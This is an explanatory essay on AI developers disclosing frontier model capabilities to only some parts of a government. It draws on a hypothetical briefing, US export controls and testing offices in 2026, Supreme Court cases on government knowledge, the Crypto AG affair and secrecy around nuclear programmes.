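# Disclosing frontier AI capabilities to one branch or faction of government

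## The parts of a government and what a developer can tell them

Selective disclosure of an AI capability happens when a developer tells some parts of a state what its system can do but not others. The office, agency or person the developer tells is the recipient, and a legislature, court or other part of the state it does not tell is an excluded branch. The choice of recipient matters because few constitutions give one office all the powers that bear on a company, and an office that does not know about a system has no occasion to use its powers.

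A hypothetical company has an unreleased model that can do most AI research unaided. The model proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and draws conclusions good enough to build the next model on. The company's chief executive asks to see the US president's national security adviser, describes the model for half an hour, and tells nobody else in government. The adviser now knows about the model, but the Secretary of Commerce, the Senate, the federal judges and the governor of the company's home state do not.

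The national security adviser heads the staff of the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 to help the president coordinate foreign, military and domestic policy. Congress funds the council every year, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), the Senate does not confirm the adviser, and neither the adviser nor the staff routinely testifies on matters of substance. *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported that President Trump formally named Rubio to the post in September 2026, while he was also Secretary of State. A secretary of state needs Senate confirmation and appears before committees, but senators questioning Rubio about embassies would have no reason to ask what a developer's chief executive had told him as adviser.

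### Who has which power over a developer

| Part of the US state | What it can do to a developer | What it needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| President's staff: chief of staff, national security adviser, cyber director, economic council | Little on its own authority; it advises the president, who can direct the agencies | Enough to say which agency should act, and how soon |
| Security agencies: the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the other intelligence services | Buy from the company or stop buying; classify information in government hands | What the model offers to attackers, defenders and foreign rivals |
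| Civilian agencies: Commerce, Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission | Test models by agreement; require export licences; enforce competition and consumer law | Which model, what it can do, and who can reach it |
| Congress and its committees | Pass laws, grant or refuse money, subpoena papers and witnesses | That a question exists, and whom to summon |
| Federal courts | Give judgment, order a party to act or stop, strike down an agency's order | A dispute that an affected party brings, with evidence |
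| State governments | Pass their own laws, sue through their attorneys general, buy or refuse to buy | What the company does in the state and what it has told customers there |

Export control is the power the US government has used most bluntly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, for their foreign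 employees and for Anthropic's own, but kept it for all other organisations. He later withdrew the controls altogether, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Commerce needed neither a vote nor a judge's approval for any of this. It also did not submit the decision to other agencies for review. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the rules did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce did need to know about the models, and it knew because Anthropic had just released them. In the hypothetical, the department has the same licensing power but no reason to use it.

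The security agencies' main leverage over a developer is money. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to the administration to keep getting federal contracts. Before signing a contract, an agency can ask for tests, terms of use and much else, but only for a product it knows about.

Congress has the widest powers but needs the most people to agree before it can use them. A single member can write a letter, as a California congressman did six days after the June order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A committee can issue a subpoena, usually by decision of its chair or its majority. A law takes both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house without it. Developers now submit their models for testing voluntarily, but Congress could,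 for instance, make testing before release compulsory, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) laid out for members. Telling Congress can mean telling only a few people. The party leaders of both houses and the heads of the two intelligence committees, known as the Gang of Eight, may hear of the most sensitive covert actions in place of the full committees.

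Judges depend on others even more than legislators do, since a court cannot start a case. Anthropic could have challenged the June order because it had a copy. The government had not published the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so anyone else suing would have had to start from the company's account. States have power as customers as well as lawmakers. California's governor, for example, has advertised a half-price deal on Claude for the state's agencies and localities. Congress can override state AI laws, however, and White House staff have urged it to, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

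In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*). It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the group's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force may therefore learn a lot, but it can act on a company only through the president or the agencies its members run.

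Parliamentary systems divide power differently. In Britain or Canada, the ministers who run the departments are members of the legislature, and they keep office only while a majority there supports them. A chief executive who tells the defence minister has therefore told a legislator, but the information may stay among a few ministers, unknown to the rest of parliament and even to most of the minister's own party. Ministers must answer questions in parliament, which an American national security adviser does not have to do in Congress, and parliament can bring down the whole government, which Congress cannot do short of impeachment. Neither power helps if no member knows what to ask. In a coalition cabinet, ministers from rival parties serve together, and each may have a motive to tell their own party.

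### Five things a developer can disclose

The chief executive in the hypothetical told the adviser only that the system exists and roughly what it does. That is enough to alarm a president, but the adviser can't check the claim and so can't tell a real advance from a sales pitch.

Test results would help with that. They show which tasks the developer set, how often the model succeeded, how it failed, and what it did when testers tried to make it misbehave. But a recipient who gets only these results depends on the developer's choice of tests. The government has its own tester in the Commerce Department, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until recently (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick re-established it in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government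 Taskforce*. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government.

Even that office might miss what matters in the hypothetical. The risks NIST names for its evaluations are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not skill at AI research. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 also relies on cyber abilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not itself define. A model that can do most AI research would probably score highly on a cyber test too, since both need very good programming. But officials could have all of the model's cyber scores and still not know that it can help build its own successor.

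Model access is permission and the means to run the model, with or without its usual safeguards. Typically the company keeps the model on its own servers and gives officials a login, which it can later cancel. An official with a login but no test results has to find out what the model can do, which could take skilled people weeks for something as open-ended as research. The adviser has capability information, meaning knowledge of what a model can do, but can't use the model. Access can also go to some and not others, as it did under Lutnick's annexed list for Mythos 5.

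Handing over the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, is a much bigger step. A recipient with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company, retrain it, remove its safeguards and make more copies, and the company cannot undo any of this. The weights come with no explanation, though, so an agency that only stored them could know less about the model than an engineer who had recently tested it.

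A developer can also disclose its plans, such as whether it will release the model, sell it to the Pentagon, or keep it internal and use it to build the next one. In the hypothetical, this may be the most urgent item to disclose. If the adviser knows that the model exists but not that the company intends to start training a successor with it next month, the White House may think it has a year to decide. The company can also disclose plans without disclosing anything else. An energy official who is helping it find electricity for a new data centre could learn how fast it intends to grow without learning why.

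### Factions, and secrets that nobody suspects

A recipient can also be a faction, meaning a group of officials within one branch who share information or aims that their colleagues or superiors do not. If the adviser tells two trusted deputies but not the president, the three of them are a faction. Factions based on shared aims are more common. According to Axios, in June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross lacked urgency. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) found that by October Bessent and Wiles were quietly encouraging some oversight of AI companies, while Michael and the investor David Sacks were wary of anything that might slow development. A developer that chooses one official to confide in also takes a side in disputes like these,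 even if it doesn't mean to.

An exclusive disclosure keeps more from everyone else if they don't suspect it. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones, using an office example that *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) retells. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what happened there, the secret is shallow and she can press for an answer. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep and she doesn't know to ask.

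Pozen, a legal scholar, adapted the idea to governments. He calls a state secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot check it or influence how the group uses it. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can estimate roughly what it is. The administration's framework for testing frontier models is a shallow secret. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the framework's existence is public, anyone can ask to see it.

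Most cases fall somewhere between the two. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know that something is hidden, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. The conversation in the hypothetical is deep by all four measures. If the adviser told ten more members of the council's staff, the secret would become a little shallower. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers might have more effect, because their job is to ask whether a plan is legal and they can take an objection elsewhere. Telling Congress in confidence would put the secret near the middle of the scale. A public announcement a year later would do little to reduce the secret's depth during the period that mattered, if by then the company had built the successor and the White House had settled its policy.

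Pozen expects deep secrets mainly in the executive branch. Congress and the courts work mostly through hearings, votes and published opinions, and each party in Congress can gain from exposing the other. So by choosing to tell the adviser rather than, say, a Senate committee, the chief executive partly determines how deep the secret will be.

The depth of a secret depends on how broadly one describes it, a problem that Pozen admits has no tidy answer. Suppose the company has said for years that it wants to automate AI research. The secret hardly exists if it is described as "the company is working on automated research", but it is about as deep as a secret gets if it is described as "the model can do it now, and the White House knows". A senator who followed the company's public statements would know its goal, but not that the company had reached it or that someone in the White House could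 tell her so.

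## Whether telling one agency counts as telling the government

Suppose that a year after the meeting in the hypothetical, a senator finds out about the model and accuses the company of hiding it from the government. The chief executive replies that he told the White House. Both statements could be true if telling the White House doesn't count as telling the government.

The question has at least three possible answers. One is that the state is a single party, much like a company, so telling one authorised official counts as telling all of it. Another is that the legislature, the executive and the courts have separate constitutional claims to know, so telling one does not satisfy the others' claims. A third is that the number of offices that know matters less than whether anyone who knows can find out what the recipient does with the information and can stop or expose it.

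### The case for each answer

The law often treats the state as one party. The United States signs contracts, owns land and appears in court under a single name. A company that sends a required report to the right office does not have to check who reads it. Officials know how their departments fit together, which most outsiders don't, so it seems fair to let officials pass the report on. Safety is another reason to accept disclosure to one agency, since some facts about a powerful model, such as how to get dangerous help out of it, probably should stay with a few people. If disclosure counted only once Congress knew, a developer might decide to tell nobody.

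Private law has detailed rules on when telling an agent counts as telling the company. The law generally treats a company as knowing whatever its agents learn about matters within their jobs, so a homeowner who tells an insurer's agent about a rotten roof has told the insurer. The rule has an exception for an agent who is working against the company for his own ends, and a customer who colludes with such an agent can't rely on having told him. An adviser who kept news of a model from the president so that his own faction could use it would look a lot like the disloyal agent.

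Under the each-branch answer, a developer has told the government only if it has told every branch. Congress decides what to spend and what to prohibit, and it can't decide sensibly about something that only the president's staff have heard of. Telling the president is a poor substitute for telling Congress, because Congress may need the information to restrain the president. But the US Constitution doesn't require a private company to volunteer information to legislators. Congress can demand information, and statutes require the executive to report certain things to it, but neither creates a duty for a developer that nobody has asked. The each-branch answer fits courts even less well, because judges are not supposed to hear about a matter privately before there is a case.

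The checking answer most directly addresses the fear about selective disclosure, that the few who know will misuse what they know. To check the adviser, a person would have to be someone he can't dismiss or silence, and would have to understand the information well enough to act on it. By that standard, telling one inspector general could count for more than telling the adviser's whole staff. But the standard is vague and gives a developer no list of offices to notify. It also makes the adequacy of the developer's disclosure depend partly on how officials behave afterwards, which the developer doesn't control.

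### What American courts have decided

American courts have often had to decide whether one office's knowledge, or one official's word, binds the rest of the government. Four Supreme Court cases, involving a wheat crop, a pension, a murder and a mental health clinic, address most of the issues. None concerns AI, so they can show only how judges reason about a government with many parts.

The closest case to the hypothetical is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), because people outside government told an official the truth and the official did not pass it on. In March 1945, farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a federally owned corporation. They told the county committee, the corporation's agent, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres on winter wheat land. The committee said the whole crop was insurable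 and recommended the application, but the written form did not mention the reseeding. A regulation the corporation had published seven weeks earlier excluded reseeded land. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and when the corporation then learned about the reseeding, it refused to pay.

The Idaho courts sided with the farmers because a private insurer would have been responsible for what its agent knew. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that they would have won against a private insurer. But he wrote that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk" that the official is exceeding his authority, even if the official doesn't know the limits of that authority. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who read the Federal Register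 closely enough to protect himself "would never get time to plant any crops". He agreed that people should be scrupulous when they deal with the government, but saw no reason why the government shouldn't be equally scrupulous with them.

Jackson's dissent is one of the best defences of the one-party answer, but the majority held that the regulation ruled out payment whatever the committee had known or said. It did not quite hold that the corporation was ignorant of the reseeding. For the chief executive in the hypothetical, this means that the adviser's rank is not enough, and he would need to find out what the law allows the adviser to settle.

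Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder in San Diego, drew a disability annuity because of poor eyesight. When he had a chance to earn more by driving a school bus, he asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn without losing the annuity. They told him he would keep it unless he went over the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But in 1982 Congress had cut this to one year. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pensions, stopped his payments for six months, a loss of $3,993. The board that heard his first appeal noted that the people who had misinformed him worked for the Navy, not OPM, and presumed that OPM would have told him about the change.

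In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against Richmond because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. Justice Anthony Kennedy imagined officials who disliked a new limit on benefits and told citizens that it did not apply. If courts then held the government to that advice, the officials would in practice have repealed an act of Congress. Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest support for treating the branches separately, because it stops the executive from giving away a power that belongs to the legislature. An adviser could not set a statute aside by telling the chief executive not to worry about it.

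The Court did not go as far as the government wanted. Government lawyers had asked for a flat rule that no official's statement can ever prevent the state from changing its position, and the Court left that question open for cases that don't involve public money. It also remarked that it had reversed every lower-court decision of this kind that it had reviewed. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, saw a large difference between asking judges to make the executive break a statute and asking them to stop it from using a lawful discretion. Export licensing involves a good deal of discretion. A developer that had relied on an official's assurance about licences might therefore have an argument, but I would not build a company on it. <br>

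Unlike those two cases, which depended on what officials had promised, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) depended on what officials knew. In September 1984 a gunman killed Dolores Dye in a New Orleans supermarket car park and drove away in her car. An informant known as Beanie, who turned out to have the car, led the police to Curtis Kyles. The police had statements from six eyewitnesses. One of them, whom the prosecutor later called the closest to the shooting, had described a man of about Beanie's height and build, more than half a foot shorter than Kyles. The police also had several statements from Beanie that contradicted one another. The prosecution told the defence that it had no evidence in Kyles's favour. The first jury could not agree, but a second convicted him of murder, and he was sentenced to death.

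Louisiana argued that the police had not shown some of this material even to the prosecutor until after the trial. The Supreme Court rejected the excuse, again by five votes to four, and ordered a new trial. It held that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of any favourable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. Justice David Souter pointed out that the state can set up procedures to get the information to its lawyers. He wrote that excusing a prosecutor who didn't know about the evidence would make the police "the final arbiters" of the government's duty to hold fair trials.

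The duty covers the people working on one prosecution, and nothing in the opinion extends it to every federal and state employee. So although the state has to answer for what its police know, the opinion doesn't establish that the whole government is one party. Souter was also more concerned with keeping a check on the police, who could decide for themselves what judges and juries saw if ignorance were an excuse. The rule protects a defendant against a state that might benefit from its own poor communication, and it doesn't support a company's claim that telling one office counts as telling the government.

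A company sometimes benefits from what the government knew. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the government is liable for three times the damages plus a penalty for each claim, and private people can sue on the government's behalf. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor and disabled people, died of a seizure in 2009 after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five people who had treated her was properly licensed. They sued the clinic's owner, arguing that its bills had falsely implied its staff were qualified.

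In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service but leaves out a violation that makes the description misleading. The violation must also be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the decision to pay. If the government pays in full despite actually knowing about a violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the violation was not material. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply this test.

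The clinic's owner then argued that the government had known and gone on paying. The First Circuit's *United States ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc.* (2016) examined which agencies had known. Various state regulators might have heard complaints in late 2009 and 2010, but hearing an allegation is different from knowing that it is true. There was also no evidence that MassHealth, which paid the bills, had heard even the allegations. The judges let the lawsuit continue but accepted that later evidence might show MassHealth had known.

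Suppose the company in the hypothetical also sells the Pentagon a chatbot, under a contract that requires it to report its most capable model. The company tells the White House adviser about the new model, but omits it from its reports and bills the Pentagon anyway. On the First Circuit's reasoning, a judge would ask what the office paying the bill knew, so having told the adviser would be a weak defence.

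Thomas's opinion also bears on what the company tells everyone else. Staying silent ordinarily isn't fraud, but telling only part of the truth can be. He gave the example of a seller who mentions two planned roads near a property but leaves out a third that might cut through it. By this reasoning, a chief executive who has never spoken to Congress is in a safer position than one who describes two models to a committee and omits a third.

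These cases give a company that informs one office little reason to expect that the law will treat the rest of the government as informed. Judges look at the decision in dispute and at who had the authority or duty to make it.

### A Swiss service that knew and ministers who did not

The Crypto AG case shows how long one office can keep a secret from the rest of a state. Crypto AG made encryption machines in Switzerland and exported them. American and German intelligence services secretly owned the firm together from 1970 until the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. Some of the exported machines had encryption weak enough for the owners to break. Most public information about the Swiss side comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the six-member parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services. GPDel heard 32 current and former officials for the inquiry.

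The federal police heard first, in 1977, when the firm's former head of research told them that German and American intelligence services owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into its machines. Army signals experts eventually examined a machine and concluded in 1983 that they could neither prove nor rule out the charge. In 1988 the police got customer lists from a source inside the firm. This contact ended when the officer responsible left, and the police seem to have forgotten they ever had the source.

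From autumn 1993 the Strategic Intelligence Service, then part of the army, had reliable information about who owned the firm and what it was exporting. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. A few months later the press reported on Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman whom Iran had imprisoned for nine months. The federal police questioned him and 20 others. The intelligence service told the police that it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. In May 1995 the police finished their report without identifying the owners.

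GPDel, parliament's oversight body, followed that investigation as it happened. In May 1994 the police wrote to it that they had found no concrete suspicion of a crime. That was true as far as they knew, but another agency had misled them. GPDel was therefore misinformed even though it had asked about the right company at the right time.

In the following decade the intelligence service obtained details of the weak encryption, with American consent, to read foreign messages. In 2010 a new Federal Intelligence Service absorbed it, and the new service's first director learned that year that the weak machines existed. In 2017 he heard how his service could exploit them, and he refused to accept a written note on the subject. His successor took the matter to the defence minister, Viola Amherd, in August 2019. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, received a note in early November, and GPDel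 received a briefing on 25 November, by which time journalists were already working on the story. The service had finished a full internal assessment in September, but Amherd did not see it until February 2020.

GPDel could not establish whether Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the mid-1990s, had known who owned the firm. The firm's managers believed that Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on its board, had told him. Villiger assumed that he had talked to Stucky about the firm but did not remember hearing who owned it, and Stucky denied knowing. The managers may have wrongly believed for years that a minister had been informed.

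The delegation held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the firm's activities because the Swiss and American services had acted in agreement. It thought that using the firm to collect intelligence about foreign countries had been lawful, but that it was wrong that no defence minister before Amherd had learned of the operation. It also thought the service had no right to decide on its own that access to foreign codes mattered more than a police investigation. According to Swissinfo, the delegation said the long concealment "also highlights shortcomings in the management and supervision" by the Federal Council. Philippe Bauer, a delegation member, nevertheless called the eavesdropping a service to the country, especially during a hostage affair in Libya.

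GPDel held Switzerland responsible as a single party, but considered separately who within the government should have known. I see no contradiction in this, because ministers would have a good reason to stay ignorant if their ignorance cancelled Switzerland's responsibility.

The Crypto AG case poses a problem for the checking answer. In 2007 GPDel, whose job was to check the service, asked for a briefing on cryptology. A fact sheet explained that many manufacturers built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, that American services and some of their allies were behind this, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. Nobody mentioned a Swiss manufacturer, then or at a second hearing in 2009. The general description was accurate, but it did not lead GPDel to Crypto AG.

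### Nuclear secrets inside two governments

In Switzerland the officials who knew were subordinates, whereas in Pakistan in 1988 knowledge was divided among the country's top leaders. Benazir Bhutto became prime minister that December, after more than a decade of military rule, but President Ghulam Ishaq Khan and the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, kept control of the nuclear programme. Bhutto knew that it existed, since her father had started it in 1972, when he was president. By her later account, though, Khan and the army kept its details from her, and she learned more from the Americans. CIA director William Webster briefed her when she visited Washington in June 1989. On the same visit she assured Congress that Pakistan neither had a nuclear device nor intended to make one.

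How little Benazir Bhutto knew about Pakistan's nuclear programme is disputed. Beg has said that she was kept informed, and both of them had reasons to tell the story their own way. American aid depended on a yearly presidential certificate that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so a prime minister who didn't know the details could give more convincing assurances than one who did. Her office fairly clearly did not give her control of the programme. A foreign company that told her something about it would have told the head of government, but the information might never have reached the people running the programme. Information given to the army might likewise never have reached her. In a milder case, Vice President Truman knew almost nothing about the American bomb until he became president.

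Clement Attlee left some of his own ministers out of the decision to build a British bomb. In October 1946, a committee of ministers discussed building a plant to enrich uranium. Hugh Dalton, who was responsible for the budget as Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, objected to the cost. Attlee took the question of the bomb itself to a new committee, GEN 163, which included neither of them. Six ministers met on 8 January 1947: Attlee, the foreign secretary Ernest Bevin, Herbert Morrison, and the ministers for defence, supply and the dominions. They agreed to go ahead, under special arrangements to keep the work secret even within the departments doing it.

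The full cabinet did not take part in the decision. Parliament heard of it on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, mentioned atomic weapons in reply to a question and declined to say more. Attlee later said he had not thought some of his colleagues fit to be trusted with such secrets.

Under the one-party answer, nothing was wrong with this. A British cabinet committee can decide for the whole government, and by convention all ministers share responsibility for the result, so Dalton and Cripps had to publicly support a decision they had no part in. Under the checking answer, it looks much worse, because Attlee left out the two men who had already objected. In both countries the secret belonged to the state, and no private company was disclosing anything. The cases are therefore evidence about who inside a government can be kept uninformed, but they provide little evidence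 about what a developer owes to whom.

### The adviser's half-hour

The chief executive in the hypothetical spoke to one adviser for half an hour. How much this counts as telling the government depends on which answer one prefers and on what the adviser does next. The table compares the original meeting with three variations.

| Whom the company tells | Has it told the state, if the state is one party? | Who knows, branch by branch? | Can anyone who knows check the recipient? |
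|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser, who tells nobody | Probably not | One office in the executive | No |
| The adviser, who tells the president | Arguably | The top of the executive | The president can check the adviser, but nobody who knows can check the president from outside |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, under a voluntary agreement | Yes, for whatever the agreement covers | One office in the executive | Its superiors in the department, if they hear of it |
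| The adviser and the Gang of Eight | Arguably | Part of the executive and eight members of Congress | Yes, though secrecy may limit what the eight can do |

Even someone who thinks of the state as one party should hesitate to say that telling the adviser in the first row counts as telling the government, since he has little power over a company himself. The Commerce Department's testing centre deals with developers routinely, so a company could reasonably expect it to pass a warning on. But after *Merrill* and *Richmond*, the company could not expect the centre to waive an export licence requirement on behalf of the rest of the department, let alone a law on behalf of Congress.

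The checking answer is the most useful of the three for judging how dangerous a disclosure is, because it separates the second row from the fourth, which the one-party answer does not. But it needs a stricter condition than it first appears to. GPDel had the power to question the Swiss service and knew in general terms about weakened machines, but it still missed the firm. A senator who had heard that "some companies are making progress on automated research" would be in much the same position. To check the adviser, she would need to know which company and model were involved, and that he had been told.

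The senator's accusation that the company hid the model from the government overstates the concealment, because part of the government does know. The adviser could go to the president that afternoon, and the president could have the Commerce Department act the next day. The accusation is also easy to rebut, since the chief executive only has to produce a record of the meeting. The senator's real complaint, that nobody told Congress, is then overlooked.

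The same words can understate the concealment if the adviser wants the secret kept. A company that hides something from the whole state has to worry about every official who might discover it. The adviser can reduce that risk in ways no company can on its own, by discouraging an agency from looking into the company or by answering a colleague's question falsely, as the Swiss service did when the police asked about Crypto AG. Telephone companies that worked secretly with the National Security Agency had a partner of this kind.

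Naming the people on each side is more accurate. If the adviser is helping, he and the company are hiding the model from Congress. If he just hasn't passed the news on, the company told him and Congress doesn't know, and whether anyone is hiding anything depends on what he and the company agreed at the meeting.

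## Which offices AI developers have told, and why

Real AI developers have told more people in government about their systems than the chief executive in the hypothetical did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI talked to White House officials, security agencies and congressional staff. But the companies told them different things at different times, and officials in other countries sometimes heard months late or only through Washington.

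### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws in software. The company gave about 40 organisations access. Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model by 23 April (cited in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

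This was awkward because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had all but blacklisted Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security" after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Even so, the NSA's specialists apparently had a use for the model. The agency protects military networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws could help with either job.

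The White House took a third position. By early May, about two months after Hegseth's declaration, it was writing guidance to let agencies get around the label and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Treasury Secretary Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles, the president's chief of staff, listened to him and helped reopen contact with the company, Axios reported in June. So although "the administration" knew about Mythos that spring, Anthropic was dealing with three different positions within it: a hostile Pentagon leadership, an NSA that was running its model, and a White House that was looking for a way around the Pentagon.

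Anthropic and OpenAI have also briefed Congress. In late April, each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the civilian cyber agency CISA. A committee aide confirmed both briefings to Axios and said they covered the companies' newest models and the risks to critical infrastructure such as power and water (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do and what this means for national security.

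Some legislators' staff knew about Mythos Preview within weeks of its limited release, so it is not a clear case of telling the executive and excluding the legislature. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, also spoke publicly about the value of such meetings. The companies' accounts of their other briefings are harder to check than the one the aide confirmed, but OpenAI probably did not invent meetings that several committees could deny.

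The two branches were still treated unequally. The committee staff got information about capabilities, while the NSA got access to the model and could try Mythos on its own problems. The briefings were also classified, so the staff could not discuss what they heard with constituents or most of their colleagues. Axios called the session one of the first in which the companies had explained the cyber threats from their new models to lawmakers. By then, dozens of private organisations already had Mythos.

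Legislators can also leave a briefing feeling uninformed. In the same period, committee members attended a separate session on jailbroken models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Members saw how these models could help someone plan a bombing or a school shooting. Representative Andy Ogles said afterward that Congress was "light years behind".

### Rival testers in Washington

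A developer that wanted to tell one civilian office about a new model would naturally have gone to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But in 2026 it was often unclear who ran CAISI or whether the White House wanted it to do the testing.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre. While he was still joining, it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In early May Commerce announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within days the web page about the agreements was gone. A source told Axios (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*) that CAISI staff had been ordered to remove it without explanation. An industry source described a tug-of-war over whether advanced testing belonged in Commerce or on the national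 security side of the government. Around the same time, the office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was drafting a framework that would have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them.

By June Cairncross and Fall were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Their offices were competing over testing, but the evidence doesn't clearly show a feud between them. The clash that Axios reported was between Cairncross and Bessent. Cairncross also had a formal connection to the centre he was competing with, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited him to manage it jointly with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Lutnick did so around April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information.

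Companies responded by going to officials they trusted. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. One source told Axios that the private sector saw him as "a sober actor". Amazon's choice also shows that a developer does not fully control which officials learn about its models, since a business partner or competitor may tell other officials.

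In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November the Associated Press gave a similar but less specific account in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the officials did not name. The two reports may describe the same arrangement, and neither rests on a published order, but different sources told the two outlets of moves to have CAISI staff report to the White House.

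Critics feared the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Fall had resigned as director after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its evaluations.

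For selective disclosure, the informal reporting line matters more than the budget. A company might tell both CAISI and the White House about a model, expecting a technical office in Commerce to form its own view. If CAISI's staff report to the White House, the company has informed only one chain of command. An informal line also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who received what. A congressional committee can ask the Commerce Secretary for the reports CAISI sent him, but he may have no record of what its staff told the White House by phone.

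### British testers and an Australian health portal

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. Britain founded the institute in 2023, and leading developers had voluntarily let it test models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

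The White House wanted American systems secured before partners got the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. This is a reasonable concern about a model that finds security flaws, since every extra group with access is another possible source of attacks. But the senior official who explained the request to Politico also gave a less technical reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

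Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and it announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model. The company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

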